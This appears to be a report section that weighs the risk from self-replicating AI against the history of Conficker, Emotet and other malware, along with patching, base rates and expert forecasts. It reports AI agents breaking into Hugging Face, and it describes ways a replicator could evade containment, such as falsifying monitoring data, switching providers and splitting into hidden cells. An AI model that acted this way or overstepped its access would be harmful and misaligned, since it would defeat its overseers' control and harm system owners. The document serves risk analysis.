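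Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics and the organizations that manage internet domain names formed the Conficker Working Group to register the domains the worm would contact before its operators could. In late 2008, the security firm FireEye had tried the same method against Srizbi, a spam botnet, but lost control after about two weeks because it couldn't afford to keep registering domains. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, describes how the larger coalition did better.

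The worm's author followed the group's work closely and released five versions in four and a half months. The third could receive updates without contacting a particular address. The fourth, Conficker C, generated 50,000 addresses a day across more than 100 national and other domains, and let infected machines pass updates directly to one another. The group had less than three weeks to organize blocking these addresses in over 100 countries. A few mistakes by the group let the author move nearly a million machines to the new version, but the group kept the author from reaching most of the botnet.

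In April 2009, machines with Conficker C began installing a fake antivirus program that cost between $50 and $100. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that nearly a million people bought it. That would be almost one buyer for every machine with Conficker C, so most buyers probably got the program some other way.

The group considered clean-up its biggest failure. The table gives counts from The Rendon Group, Asghari and colleagues, and, for 2011, Microsoft, as reported by Dark Reading (2012).

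| Date | Count | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 5 to 15 million | Range of estimates for all infected computers |
| April 2009 | Over 1 million | Internet addresses with Conficker C |
| Late 2009 | 5 to 13 million | Computers with earlier versions |
| December 2009 | 300,000 to 400,000 | Internet addresses with Conficker C |
| End of 2011 | 1.7 million | Microsoft's count of infected computers |
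| 2014 | Nearly 1 million | Infected computers, from sinkhole logs |

The rows don't form a single series. A sinkhole records internet addresses, and some providers give each customer a new address every day, so one computer can look like several. Asghari and colleagues reduced this problem by counting the addresses that appeared in an average hour. This hourly count is too low as a total but is suitable for comparing countries and years.

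By their measure, infections peaked around the end of 2010, almost two years after the group began blocking addresses. Conficker didn't need its author's help to spread, so cutting off the author had no effect on its growth. The worm stopped growing when it ran out of vulnerable machines. After that, the number of infections in the median country fell by about 0.9 per cent a week, and the share that disappeared in a year was

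1 − e^(−0.009 × 52) ≈ 37 per cent.

At that rate, a botnet of 5.5 million machines would still have had just under a million in September 2014, which fits the last row of the table.

Several governments and industry groups tried to speed up the clean-up. National centres in countries such as Germany, Japan and Australia passed lists of infected customers to internet providers and offered help with removal. Asghari and colleagues compared 62 countries and found no sign that the centres made a difference. The *p*-value for the clean-up rate was 0.54, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than half the time. After adjustment for how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows, national levels of technological development and software piracy explained 78 per cent of the variation in how bad the Conficker outbreak got. In many countries, the worm disappeared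 more slowly than those versions of Windows did, so its victims replaced or upgraded their computers later than other people.

Some providers may have ignored the lists because Conficker had no operator and so seemed harmless. But the infected machines were still open to other malware. Over six weeks, about 15 per cent of the addresses infected with GameOver Zeus, a more dangerous botnet, also appeared in Conficker's logs. The overlap was 6 per cent when the researchers compared the logs day by day. Two North American providers that did warn their customers said that some customers ignored repeated notices and others were soon reinfected with Conficker.

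### Emotet

Emotet, a botnet used to spread other malware, had infected more than 1.6 million devices. In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took control of its servers (Eurojust, *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action*, 2021). They also redirected the infected machines to police servers (The Record, *Global Operation Takes Down Part of Emotet, ‘World’s Most Dangerous Malware’*).

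Emotet returned nine and a half months later. On 14 November, researchers saw computers infected with another botnet, TrickBot, start to download it. Security Affairs' *Operation Reacharound* describes this as an attempt to rebuild Emotet with TrickBot's infrastructure. TrickBot had itself survived a takedown, after which Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues at the security company Check Point found more than 140,000 TrickBot victims in 149 countries.

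By March 2022, the new Emotet had infected about 130,000 machines in 179 countries, according to Black Lotus Labs' *What Global Network Visibility Reveals about the Resurgence* (2022). It had reached 8 per cent of its earlier total in less than four months. The takedown had set Emotet's operators back by most of a year and deprived them of most of their machines. But Emotet could return because other criminals still had machines to lend and somebody still had the code.

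The Conficker Working Group spent years controlling the internet addresses that the worm contacted for instructions, but it couldn't clean the infected machines. Police took over Emotet's whole network, but its operators later built another. Both operations contained a botnet without eradicating it, which was enough for most purposes.

### Containing an AI replicator

Containment was enough for Conficker because a copy without orders did little except spread. An AI replicator that carries its own model could still choose targets and act on them if defenders cut it off from its operator or from all the other copies. A million such copies left running for years would be much more dangerous than the million computers that still had Conficker in 2014.

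Some AI replicators may have no operator or central server to seize, as with the worm that Guan and colleagues built to run on hijacked machines. Others depend on a central point, such as the hosted model behind a text-file agent or the few GPU servers from which a worm directs ordinary computers. Shutting off that model or those servers would disable many copies at once, and more thoroughly than a sinkhole does, because the copies could no longer plan.

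An agent that loses its account can look for another provider. Defenders would then face a similar problem to the one they had with Conficker, where they had to block every address the worm might use because its author needed only one. The group fighting Conficker persuaded domain managers in more than 100 countries to cooperate, so AI providers might also be persuaded to refuse the same customer. That would be harder if the agent kept changing its name and method of payment, or if a provider in one country had no interest in helping.

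Defenders also contained Conficker because they could predict what it would do. Every copy of a given version used the same formula to generate addresses, and researchers worked out the first version's formula fairly easily. Conficker's author needed weeks to respond to each countermeasure. An AI replicator might respond within hours, and its copies might respond in different ways.

A self-replicating AI's weights are easier to recognize than its behaviour. Unmodified copies of an open-weight model are identical, so a security program could search for the file's hash, a short code calculated from its contents. Changing a single number in the weights would change the hash, but it wouldn't hide the file's size, which would still be several gigabytes or more. The bigger problem is that many people run the same models legitimately, so finding one on a company's server doesn't show that anything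 is wrong.

Running the model also takes a lot of computing power. According to the Rendon Group, owners didn't notice Conficker partly because it used little of their machines' processing power and bandwidth. A language model would noticeably slow most home computers. In a data centre, the owner of expensive GPUs would see that they were busy and would probably wipe them if a replicator openly took them over. A replicator might try to hide by taking only a small share of the machines and falsifying the monitoring data, but it would then have much less computing power.

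But people may not watch such machines closely. OpenAI's agents planned and carried out the break-in at Hugging Face while running on computers under OpenAI's control, and they continued for days. If one of the companies with the most to lose can miss this, others presumably can too. OpenAI can fix its monitoring, but nobody is responsible for monitoring millions of old television boxes.

On neglected devices, even a slow replicator could persist. If owners cleaned 0.9 per cent of infected machines a week, an infection would last 111 weeks on average, and the reproduction number *R* would exceed 1 if each copy infected more than one other machine on average in that time. This slightly overstates how long infections last, because 0.9 per cent is the net weekly fall in Conficker infections, and the worm was still infecting new machines as the total fell. But the Toronto worm went through about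 five generations in a week, so a replicator that could run on neglected devices at all would almost certainly spread faster than people removed it, until it ran out of devices to infect.

### Patching against AI-written exploits

AI can also help defenders. The offence-defence balance describes whether a new technology helps attackers or defenders more. Halstead and Righetti examine this balance for worms at each stage between the discovery of a flaw and its repair.

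| Stage | Who gains from AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Unclear | Both sides can use the same models |
| Writing exploits | Attackers | They can attack sooner |
| Writing patches | Defenders | They can publish a repair sooner |
| Installing patches | Attackers, for up to about three months | AI does little to speed up users and IT departments |
| Testing software before release | Defenders, in the longer term | Developers can remove flaws before anyone has a copy to attack |

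One forecast is that the release of a more capable model will increase the risk for between two weeks and three months, while patches exist but many people have not installed them. Defenders could begin to benefit after 6 to 12 months, as software that developers have tested with AI replaces older versions. The later effects are less clear because they depend on how much new software people write and whether AI keeps finding flaws in it.

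People install patches faster than they used to. Between 2008 and 2014, it took around 100 days for half of users to install a given patch. Halstead and Righetti think that 90 per cent of users of popular software now do so within two weeks to three months, though they have little recent data. When attackers were exploiting flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email servers in 2021, administrators patched 80 per cent of the servers within 10 days and more than 92 per cent within 23. That was probably faster than usual because the attacks had already started.

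A rough calculation shows why the speed of the attacker matters too. If users install a patch at a steady rate and 90 per cent of them have it after *T* days, the share still vulnerable after *t* days is

0.1^(*t*/*T*).

| Time for 90% of users to install the patch | Still vulnerable after 1 day | Still vulnerable after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 85% | 0.7% |
| 30 days | 93% | 10% |
| 90 days | 97% | 46% |

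Fast patching protects very well against an attacker who needs a month to write an exploit, but very little against one who needs a day. Google has already found an AI system that turns patches into exploits. The calculation also understates the risk to the slowest users, because some machines never get the patch, and Conficker persisted on such machines for years.

Companies and governments can influence this period. Halstead and Righetti asked survey respondents about giving vetted defenders a four-month head start with a powerful model before it was released for anyone to download. The defenders in the scenario were Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three organizations that pay or employ people to find flaws. The median expert and the median superforecaster both expected this to reduce the risk compared with immediate open release, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. Several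 doubted four months would be long enough. Some thought the later open release would undo much of the benefit, which seems right for machines still unpatched by then.

### The dispute over defence

Project Glasswing tries to give defenders an advantage by using frontier models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos to find software flaws, so that developers can repair them before attackers have equally capable models. People who expect defenders to win base much of their case on efforts like this. They argue that if one frontier model has attacked a system many times and another has repaired every weakness it found, a worm running a much smaller model is unlikely to find a way in. Defenders will also have far more computing power than any replicator.

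This argument is convincing for systems that someone has tested and patched in this way. A small model on a hijacked computer would have to find a flaw that a stronger model had missed. The people who maintain Windows or a major web browser can also protect hundreds of millions of users with one patch.

Critics reply that most organizations are nowhere near that standard. One security specialist in the 2026 debate estimated that at least two in three companies could not hold off a moderately skilled attacker for more than a few weeks. The figure is only his impression, though he tried to allow for the fact that the companies he works with have often just been hacked. He considers hospitals among the worst. He says simple tools that don't use AI can already find the most serious mistakes in a company's network, but IT departments rarely run them. He worries more about machines still in use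 that run Windows XP than about new flaws Mythos might find.

If he is right, better models for finding flaws will not help much, because the flaws are already known. The Toronto worm relied on known flaws. Project Glasswing, as he understands it, looks for new flaws and does not fix old ones. An AI system that could safely repair a company's network while people were using it would be more useful, but it would need permission to change important machines, which many organizations would hesitate to give.

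Critics also point out that a replicator on stolen hardware gets its computing power for free, while a hospital has to pay for its defences and for someone to run them. The total computing power on each side may therefore matter less than how much of it reaches the weakest targets. For example, OpenAI or Microsoft could have a million GPUs and use none of them to protect a particular hospital.

The incidents of 2026 support the critics on the current state of security. Shai-Hulud got past npm's new scanner, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face came from a company with some of the best models in the world. But the Hugging Face case is weaker evidence against the optimists than it seems, because they predict that defenders with frontier models will beat weaker replicators, and here the attackers were themselves frontier models. The case does show that a strong model doesn't protect a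 company that hasn't used it to check its own systems.

Companies may improve their defences after more attacks of this kind, as Microsoft did in 2003 and 2004, after which major worms became rare. Halstead and Righetti expect serious attacks to have the same effect again. However, Microsoft acted only after several years of major outbreaks, and it could update most of the world's personal computers. Nobody can do that for the cheap devices that may soon be able to run small AI models.

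### Could the spread become irreversible?

In 2024, researchers at a French AI safety centre published a post arguing that people were paying too little attention to autonomous replication and adaptation. They used the term for an AI system's ability to copy itself, earn the money it needs and change its methods to avoid being shut down. They thought the release of such a system might be irreversible.

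They argued that if the model was open-weight or had leaked, people would already be sharing it on networks from which nobody could delete it. Restarting every cloud company's servers would not be enough, since copies could lie dormant on private computers or someone could launch the model again. A single surviving copy could restart the process. Switching off the internet would stop food deliveries to cities.

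The history of botnets supports the post's argument about persistence. Conficker had no ability to plan, yet defenders could not remove it from the last million machines. The post also argues that copies which avoid removal and gain resources would leave more descendants, so the population would become better at both and might eventually compete with people for energy and other resources. The main author put the chance of a gradual, irreversible loss of control at 60 per cent if a system could hide successfully and resist shutdown. He thought the first replicators would probably be too crude for this and did not expect them to kill everyone. He wanted an international treaty to prevent anyone from building the later ones.

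Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that self-replicating AIs were not a very compelling threat. They would have to operate on the fringes of society, avoiding people who wanted to shut them down. To remain important, they would have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies while using a small fraction of their computing power. If they grew large enough to spend a lot of money, they would attract police attention. Ngo accepted that a superintelligent replicator could overcome all this. For systems around human level, he was more worried about the millions of AIs that companies would deliberately assign to sensitive tasks, including developing better AI.

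He added that researchers had first proposed tests of self-replication as a convenient measure of a model's general abilities, because a model that can't rent a server and keep itself running probably can't do anything worse. People had then begun to treat self-replication itself as the main danger. He compared this to worrying about North Korea's weapons programme while the United States and China raced to build something far more destructive. He thought that if those two governments could agree to stop, they could also deal with the smaller problem.

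Ngo's reply mostly does not address the claim about persistence. He argues that replicators would not matter much even if nobody could remove the last copy. Another participant, who later helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, thought that AIs at roughly human level could be very difficult to eliminate even if governments tried hard. In his view, the AIs could pay people to buy GPUs in shops, set up sham companies and divide themselves into hundreds of independent cells, as insurgent groups do. But he thought the world could deny them most of the GPU supply, and he did not claim that these skills alone would let them do significant damage.

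Ngo's case is weaker because he assumes governments and companies would keep acting against self-replicating AI. Another reply to him pointed out that no known law forbids an autonomous AI from existing, and that people might tolerate one that earned its money honestly. Similarly, internet providers may have left Conficker alone because it was no longer doing anything. Unlike Conficker's abandoned copies, a quiet population of self-replicating AIs could accumulate money and computers while it was left alone.

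The disagreement therefore depends heavily on whether replicators could keep improving. Ngo's comparison with AI companies is persuasive if replicators have to train their own models, which would take far more computing power than they are likely to have. But the post's main author answered that other people would provide much of the improvement by making open-weight models smaller and cheaper to run. A replicator could download each new model as it came out. It would still be weaker than the best systems available to defenders, but more capable than it was when they failed to remove it a few years earlier.

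## What a record without catastrophe implies about AI

No AI replicator is known to have spread outside a test environment, so nobody can settle the dispute over containment from past outbreaks. The malware argument relies instead on the record since 1988, in which ordinary malware has caused no civilizational harm. That record is more reassuring if malware had many real chances to cause a catastrophe, and if AI replicators are similar enough to ordinary malware for the comparison to hold.

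### Zero catastrophes in 38 years

Suppose that every major worm had the same unknown chance *p* of causing civilizational harm, independently of the others. The chance that all 17 major worms on record would fail to cause it is (1 − *p*)^17. If *p* were high, such a clean record would be surprising. Statisticians often look for the value of *p* at which a record this clean would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

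*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/17) ≈ 16 per cent.

This is the 95 per cent upper bound. Given only the count, it would not be very surprising if one major worm in six were catastrophic and the world had been lucky.

Counting years gives a similar result. If catastrophes happen at an average rate of *r* per year, the chance of none in 38 years is e^(−38*r*), which falls to 5 per cent when *r* is about 0.079, or 7.9 per cent a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one catastrophe in the next ten years would be

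1 − e^(−0.79) ≈ 55 per cent.

The 38 clean years therefore don't rule out better than even odds of a catastrophe within a decade.

Laplace's rule of succession gives a single estimate of the risk rather than a deliberately pessimistic upper bound. It assumes that, before considering the record, every yearly chance of catastrophe from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. After *n* years without a catastrophe, the chance of at least one in the next *m* years is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). With *n* = 38, the chance for the next ten years is 10/49, or about 20 per cent.

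Neither number is a forecast. A true rate of zero would fit the record perfectly, and the upper bound is no reason to think the real rate is close to it. Laplace's rule does produce a probability, but only by starting from an assumption that nobody would accept here, which puts the chance of a catastrophe in the first year, before any evidence, at 50 per cent. Another common starting assumption, which gives more weight to chances near 0 and near 100 per cent, lowers the ten-year estimate from 20 to 11 per cent from the same evidence.

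Both methods also use only the number of catastrophes. NotPetya, probably the most expensive worm, cost about 0.012 per cent of a year's world output, and we know roughly why it cost no more. People who take such facts into account arrive at much lower estimates. In the survey by Halstead and Righetti, the median expert gave a 0.095 per cent chance that worms that damage data would cause between $1 trillion and $10 trillion of damage in 2026, assuming no further progress in AI, and the median superforecaster gave 0.1 per cent. Even $10 trillion, about an eighth of world output in 2017, might fall short of civilizational harm.

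The results also depend heavily on what counts as a trial.

| What counts as one trial | Trials without a catastrophe | 95% upper bound per trial | Laplace's estimate for the next trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| A major worm that damaged data | 4 | 53% | 17% |
| Any major worm | 17 | 16% | 5.3% |
| A year since 1988 | 38 | 7.6% | 2.5% |
| A malicious program created in 2007 | 700,000 | 0.0004% | 0.0001% |

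(The bound for a year is 7.6 per cent and not 7.9 because a rate of 0.079 allows for the occasional year with two catastrophes.)

Counting every malicious program ever written makes the risk per program look tiny but does not lower the risk per year. Attackers created more than 700,000 programs in 2007 alone, which brings the bound down to about one in 230,000 per program. If they write another 700,000 next year, the same bound allows for three catastrophes that year, because the 2007 programs provide only one year of evidence.

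Most past worms, viruses and botnets could never have caused civilizational harm. A program that makes a computer click on adverts won't bring down a power grid, however many times someone runs it, so its failure to do so is no evidence about a program that might. The same applies, to a lesser degree, to the 13 major worms that damaged no data. Leaving them out raises the upper bound on the chance of catastrophe from 16 to 53 per cent. If we count only deliberate attempts at worldwide destruction by a capable attacker, there may have been no trials, in which case the record sets no bound.

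### Rare losses, changing conditions and shared causes

Damage figures contain more information than a count of catastrophes, but a few events dominate them. Halstead and Righetti think the largest worm attacks should account for most of the expected harm, because worms spread exponentially. Since 2009, two worms that damaged data have each cost at least $1 billion. Together they cost about $11 billion, of which NotPetya caused around $10 billion. An analyst who stopped counting in early June 2017, after WannaCry but before NotPetya, would have missed most of that total.

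Estimating the risk of a far larger worm means guessing how quickly worms become rarer as they become more costly. Halstead and Righetti put the historical rate of billion-dollar worms of this kind at about 13 per cent a year. If worms that cost ten times as much are ten times as rare, one that costs at least $10 trillion should occur about once in 77,000 years. If they are only about three times as rare, it should occur about once in 770 years. With only two historical cases, we can't tell which is closer. The most damage a worm could do may also be well below $10 trillion, because it eventually runs out of vulnerable machines. That is a good reason to doubt the once-in-770-years estimate for worms, but it comes from knowing how worms work, not from the clean record.

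The calculations also treat all 38 years as alike. In 1988 the internet had perhaps 60,000 machines, and few basic services depended on it, so the lack of a civilizational catastrophe that year is weak evidence of safety. Counting only the 17 years from 2009 to 2025 raises the upper bound for the next decade from 55 to 83 per cent. However, defences have improved greatly since 2003, so a worm like those of that period could probably do less today. Models that are good at writing exploits appeared only in 2026, so nearly all of the record predates the change relevant to AI replicators.

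Finally, the trials were not independent. WannaCry and NotPetya used exploits from the same leak, so it may be better to count them as one. Doing so leaves three trials among the worms that damaged data and raises the bound from 53 to 63 per cent.

Shared causes would matter more for AI than for earlier malware. Copies of one model have mostly the same abilities and tendencies, so 10,000 copies that behave well may provide little more evidence than one. An open-weight model that could write elite exploits would become available to every attacker at the same time, much as the leaked tools did in 2017. Many outbreaks could then follow several quiet years, and the average over those years would not have predicted them.

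### The reference class problem

All of these figures are about malware. An AI replicator belongs to that class and to many others, and the risk estimate can change a great deal depending on which one we choose.

The same difficulty arises within the record of worms. Suppose a government releases a new worm that uses an elite exploit, and we want to know how likely it is to damage data. Four of the 17 major worms (24 per cent) damaged data, as did two of the five that used elite exploits and both of those released by governments. The new worm belongs to all three groups. The worms released by governments may resemble it most closely, but there are only two, and both depended on the same leak.

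Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Many used to think it affected only people who define probability as frequency. Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that it also affects the other main accounts of probability, as long as they offer any guidance on what to believe. Someone who calls a 1 per cent risk her personal degree of belief still has to explain why 1 per cent is reasonable, usually by comparing the case with others.

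Hájek divides the problem into two questions. The first is what the probability of an event is. He answers that it is always relative to some condition, so an event has no single probability. The chance that a worm damages data given that it is a major worm and the chance given that a government released it are different quantities, so they don't contradict each other. The second question is which condition should guide someone making a decision, and Hájek concedes that his answer to the first leaves this open.

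The malware argument applies to AI the chance that a self-replicating program will cause a catastrophe. But an AI replicator is also a new technology, can adapt to its surroundings and may seek resources. Premise 3, that AI replicators are similar to malware in the respects that matter, implies that these properties would barely change the estimate. More years without a malware catastrophe can't confirm this, because malware has mostly lacked these properties.

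### Epidemics, invasive species and organized humans

Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, looked for a reference class among past catastrophes. His *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* lists 85 events that killed at least 0.1 per cent of the world's population: 33 wars, 28 famines, 15 epidemics, six cases of forced labour and three natural disasters. Eleven events since 1500 killed at least 1 per cent of humanity within a decade, a rate of about 2 per cent a year. Events that killed 10 per cent were about a tenth as common, which implies roughly a 5 per cent chance of one in the next 25 years.

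Steinhardt also studied animal extinctions, and he found that a few kinds of cause recur in both records. Some are natural events that are huge from the start, such as changes in climate. Others are self-replicating organisms that their victims have not adapted to, including new diseases and invasive species. Most of the rest are coordinated groups of people who want land, resources or power. He reasons that anything that does global harm must either begin on a global scale or have a way of reaching it, such as copying or coordination. AI systems can copy themselves and might learn to coordinate in much larger groups than people can. He therefore expected AI to add another 10 percentage points to the 5 per cent risk over 25 years, though this was a personal estimate.

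The extinction record suggests why most replicators don't destroy their victims. Prey evolve defences alongside their predators, and when prey become scarce, the predators starve and the prey recover. A disease that kills too many of its hosts can no longer spread. Humans escaped these limits because they ate many kinds of food and could live almost anywhere, so they could hunt one species to extinction while living off others. About 34 per cent of mammal species disappeared between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, when the expected figure was about 4 per cent. Steinhardt concludes that human hunting was probably the main cause outside islands.

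A worm that relies on a single flaw resembles a predator with a single prey. An AI replicator that could break into machines, rent them or persuade someone to provide them would have several ways to spread, so blocking one would not stop it. The analogy is loose, but the worst invasive species also had several sources of food, and malware had no equivalent.

Steinhardt chose his cases because they ended in catastrophe, so his counts don't measure what share of replicators cause one. That share must be far smaller than the share of catastrophes that involved a replicator, since most germs and introduced species never cause a catastrophe. Malware is also a new self-replicator, and it has caused no catastrophe by his definition. He similarly acknowledges that many new technologies have appeared and none has yet caused a catastrophe on this scale, which should lower our estimate for AI.

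In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff (2023) compared a wider range of classes. He asked how likely superhuman AI would be to cause human extinction. Extinction is a more extreme outcome than civilizational harm, and superhuman AI would be far more capable than today's replicators. The table gives his results for a 50-year period.

| Reference class | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Weighted average |
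|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
| Inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Serious defects in consumer products | Almost 0 | 59% | 2.3% |
| Harm from AI systems so far | 0 | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0 | 0.06% | 0.005% |

The highest average is more than 1,000 times the lowest. Decisions about what to count also cause much of the variation within a class. About half of all species of large animals went extinct soon after humans arrived, so the estimate is 50 per cent if the class is "humans". But the other great apes are also intelligent, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, they have driven no species to extinction. Dividing this estimate by the eight species of great ape gives about 6 per cent, and dividing it by 450 species of primate gives 0.1 per cent. Adding harmless primates lowers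 the estimate, just as adding harmless programs lowers the bound for malware.

His figures for inventions are also weak because nobody has observed a human extinction. They rest on a count of zero and the same starting assumption that gave 11 per cent for malware over ten years, so an invention looks safer or more dangerous depending on how finely he divides the history of technology. The low figures for asteroids and similar threats have a different weakness, because only people whose world has survived can study its record.

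Critics call this approach "reference-class tennis", because each side answers the other's favourite comparison with one of its own. Freitas-Groff accepts that this happens but thinks the approach is still informative, because some classes are more plausible than others and people can see which ones a high or low estimate requires. In his results, the more someone relies on what humans did to other animals, the more worried about AI they should be. His list does not include malware, which is one of the more reassuring classes available. Someone who relied on malware alone would need an argument for leaving out the rest.

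### Mixing the classes

A person who is unsure which class is right can give each one a weight. Suppose she thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that AI replicators will behave like malware, and that a major outbreak would then have a 0.1 per cent chance of causing civilizational harm. She gives the remaining 10 per cent to a more dangerous class, in which the chance is 5 per cent. Her overall estimate for one major outbreak is

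0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.09% + 0.5% = 0.59%.

The dangerous class contributes about 85 per cent of the total, although she thinks it is probably the wrong class. The next table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

| Change | Overall estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.59% |
| Malware risk falls from 0.1% to zero | 0.50% |
| Weight on the dangerous class rises to 20% | 1.08% |
| Weight on the dangerous class falls to 1% | 0.15% |

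Even proof that malware could never cause a catastrophe would lower her estimate of the risk from AI only slightly, whereas doubling the weight on the dangerous class would almost double it. Researchers could spend years refining the estimate for malware and barely change the estimate for AI, because most of the uncertainty is about whether malware is the right comparison.

Experience with AI replicators would make more difference. The chance of 20 major outbreaks passing without a catastrophe is 36 per cent if AI replicators belong to the dangerous class and 98 per cent if they belong to the malware class. After such a record, by Bayes' rule, her weight on the dangerous class should fall from 10 to about 4 per cent, and her estimate for the next outbreak to 0.29 per cent. This assumes that the outbreaks are independent and that later replicators are no more capable than earlier ones. The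 second assumption seems unlikely to hold if AI keeps improving.

Mixing reference classes is open to abuse, since anyone can invent an alarming class and insist on giving it some weight. Each class's weight therefore has to be justified. An AI replicator's ability to plan new attacks is a reason to give malware less weight, while the size of its model files and its need for scarce hardware are reasons to restore some of that weight.

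The estimate also depends on the method of averaging. Freitas-Groff reports an ordinary weighted average, which puts the overall probability of extinction at about 4 per cent, and a geometric one, which gives large values less influence and puts it at about 0.03 per cent. In the example above, a geometric average of the odds would give about 0.15 per cent instead of 0.59. But if the weights are the probabilities that each class is the right one, the rules of probability require the ordinary average.

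### The GovAI risk model

Halstead and Righetti avoid choosing a single reference class by breaking the risk into parts. If *p*ᵢ is the chance that attackers of type *i* are both able and willing to release a worm that damages data within a year, the chance of at least one attack from any of the five types is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)(1 − *p*₄)(1 − *p*₅).

Multiplying *P* by the damage from one attack gives the expected damage from the first major worm. The analysis covers only the first because it had no good way to model what would follow. The first worm could either frighten companies into improving their security or inspire imitators.

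The table uses their median estimates for a world without further progress in AI. The last column multiplies the other three.

| Attacker | Can develop an elite exploit | Can build the rest of the worm | At least one is willing | Chance of an attack in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist hacker | About 0 | 1% | 99% | About 0 |
| Professional hacker working alone | 0.1% | 8% | 85% | 0.007% |
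| Team of ten experienced hackers | 6% | 33% | 4% | 0.08% |
| State team of about 100 | 33% | 100% | 4% | 1.3% |
| State team of about 1,000 | 95% | 100% | 3% | 2.9% |

Together these estimates give about a 4.2 per cent chance of an attack in a year. If the worm caused $10 billion in damage, the expected damage would be about $420 million a year. If it caused $100 billion, the expected damage would be $4.2 billion a year. Halstead and Righetti ran simulations over a range of values instead of multiplying the medians, and they let the damage vary from $1 billion to $150 billion.

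They then supposed that anyone could download an AI model with no safeguards, and that it enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. This raised their estimate of the expected damage from the first major worm by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. The estimates are very uncertain, with the top of each 90 per cent interval 10 to 100 times the bottom.

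The way they treat groups of attackers affects the answer. They assume that all attackers of one type are equally capable, so either every professional hacker can build the worm or none can. If AI raised only the professional hackers' chance of developing an exploit, from 0.1 to 25 per cent, their chance of an attack would become

0.25 × 0.08 × 0.85 = 1.7 per cent.

But if abilities vary, 2 per cent of professional hackers (0.25 × 0.08) could build the worm. If willingness is independent of skill, the chance that at least one of them is willing is 1 − 0.15^0.02, or about 3.7 per cent, more than twice as high. Halstead and Righetti say that, in retrospect, they should perhaps have modelled the number of attackers separately.

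### The survey

To check their model, Halstead and Righetti also asked people to estimate the risk directly. Working with the Forecasting Research Institute, they invited 33 people and paid participants about $700 each on average. Thirteen superforecasters and eight security experts answered in July and August 2025, although two of the experts completed only a shorter version of the survey. A second round that winter again had 13 superforecasters but only four experts. The direct estimates below come from the larger first round.

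| Median estimate for 2026 | No further AI progress | AI gives many hackers elite exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm costing at least $10 billion: experts | About 12% | 41% |
| Chance of a worm costing at least $10 billion: superforecasters | About 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms: experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| Expected damage from all such worms: superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

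Both groups thought that widespread access to elite exploits would roughly triple the chance of a $10 billion worm. Respondents mentioned the large number of willing hackers and said that less skilled attackers are more likely to cause enormous damage by accident.

The totals for expected damage are less believable. Even without further AI progress, the totals are at least ten times the historical average, which Halstead and Righetti put at around $1 billion a year. Halstead and Righetti call these baseline answers implausible. Very unlikely disasters may account for much of the gap. A 0.095 per cent chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion adds between about $1 billion and $9.5 billion to the expected total, and few people can reliably tell a chance of one in 1,000 from one in 10,000. The estimated increase is probably more trustworthy than the totals, because someone who exaggerates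 the damage in both scenarios by the same factor will still get the ratio right.

The ratio could still be wrong. The summary that respondents read beforehand may have influenced them, and some of the experts had also commented on drafts of the report. Halstead and Righetti recruited experts who were easy to reach, and respondents could not discuss their answers with one another. Most questions were about a hypothetical AI model, so nobody can ever score those answers. With so few experts, one or two different replies could have moved the median considerably.

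In both groups, the median response favoured keeping such a model on the developer's servers, with safeguards against misuse, over letting anyone download it. Respondents expected these measures to stop mainly less skilled attackers, and many worried that a sophisticated group could steal the weights, remove the safeguards and sell exploits as a service.

The survey ended before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026. According to Anthropic, Mythos produced working exploits 181 times from a set of flaws in Firefox, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. None of the published exploits met every condition for an elite exploit, and Anthropic's experts had produced them with large computing budgets. But the situation that respondents had to imagine in 2025 is now much closer. If they had seen Mythos first, their estimates for a world without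 further AI progress would probably have been higher too, because that world would have included Mythos.

Halstead and Righetti studied people who use AI to write worms, and they left out worms that rewrite their own code after release. They also limited the damage in their model to $150 billion, so no combination of values in it can produce civilizational harm. Applying their method to an AI replicator with its own aims would mean replacing human willingness with the chance that the system would choose to do serious harm. Halstead and Righetti could look at who had released worms in the past, but there is no comparable record for AI replicators. The damage from a system that could keep changing its methods might also exceed the limits they set for a worm.
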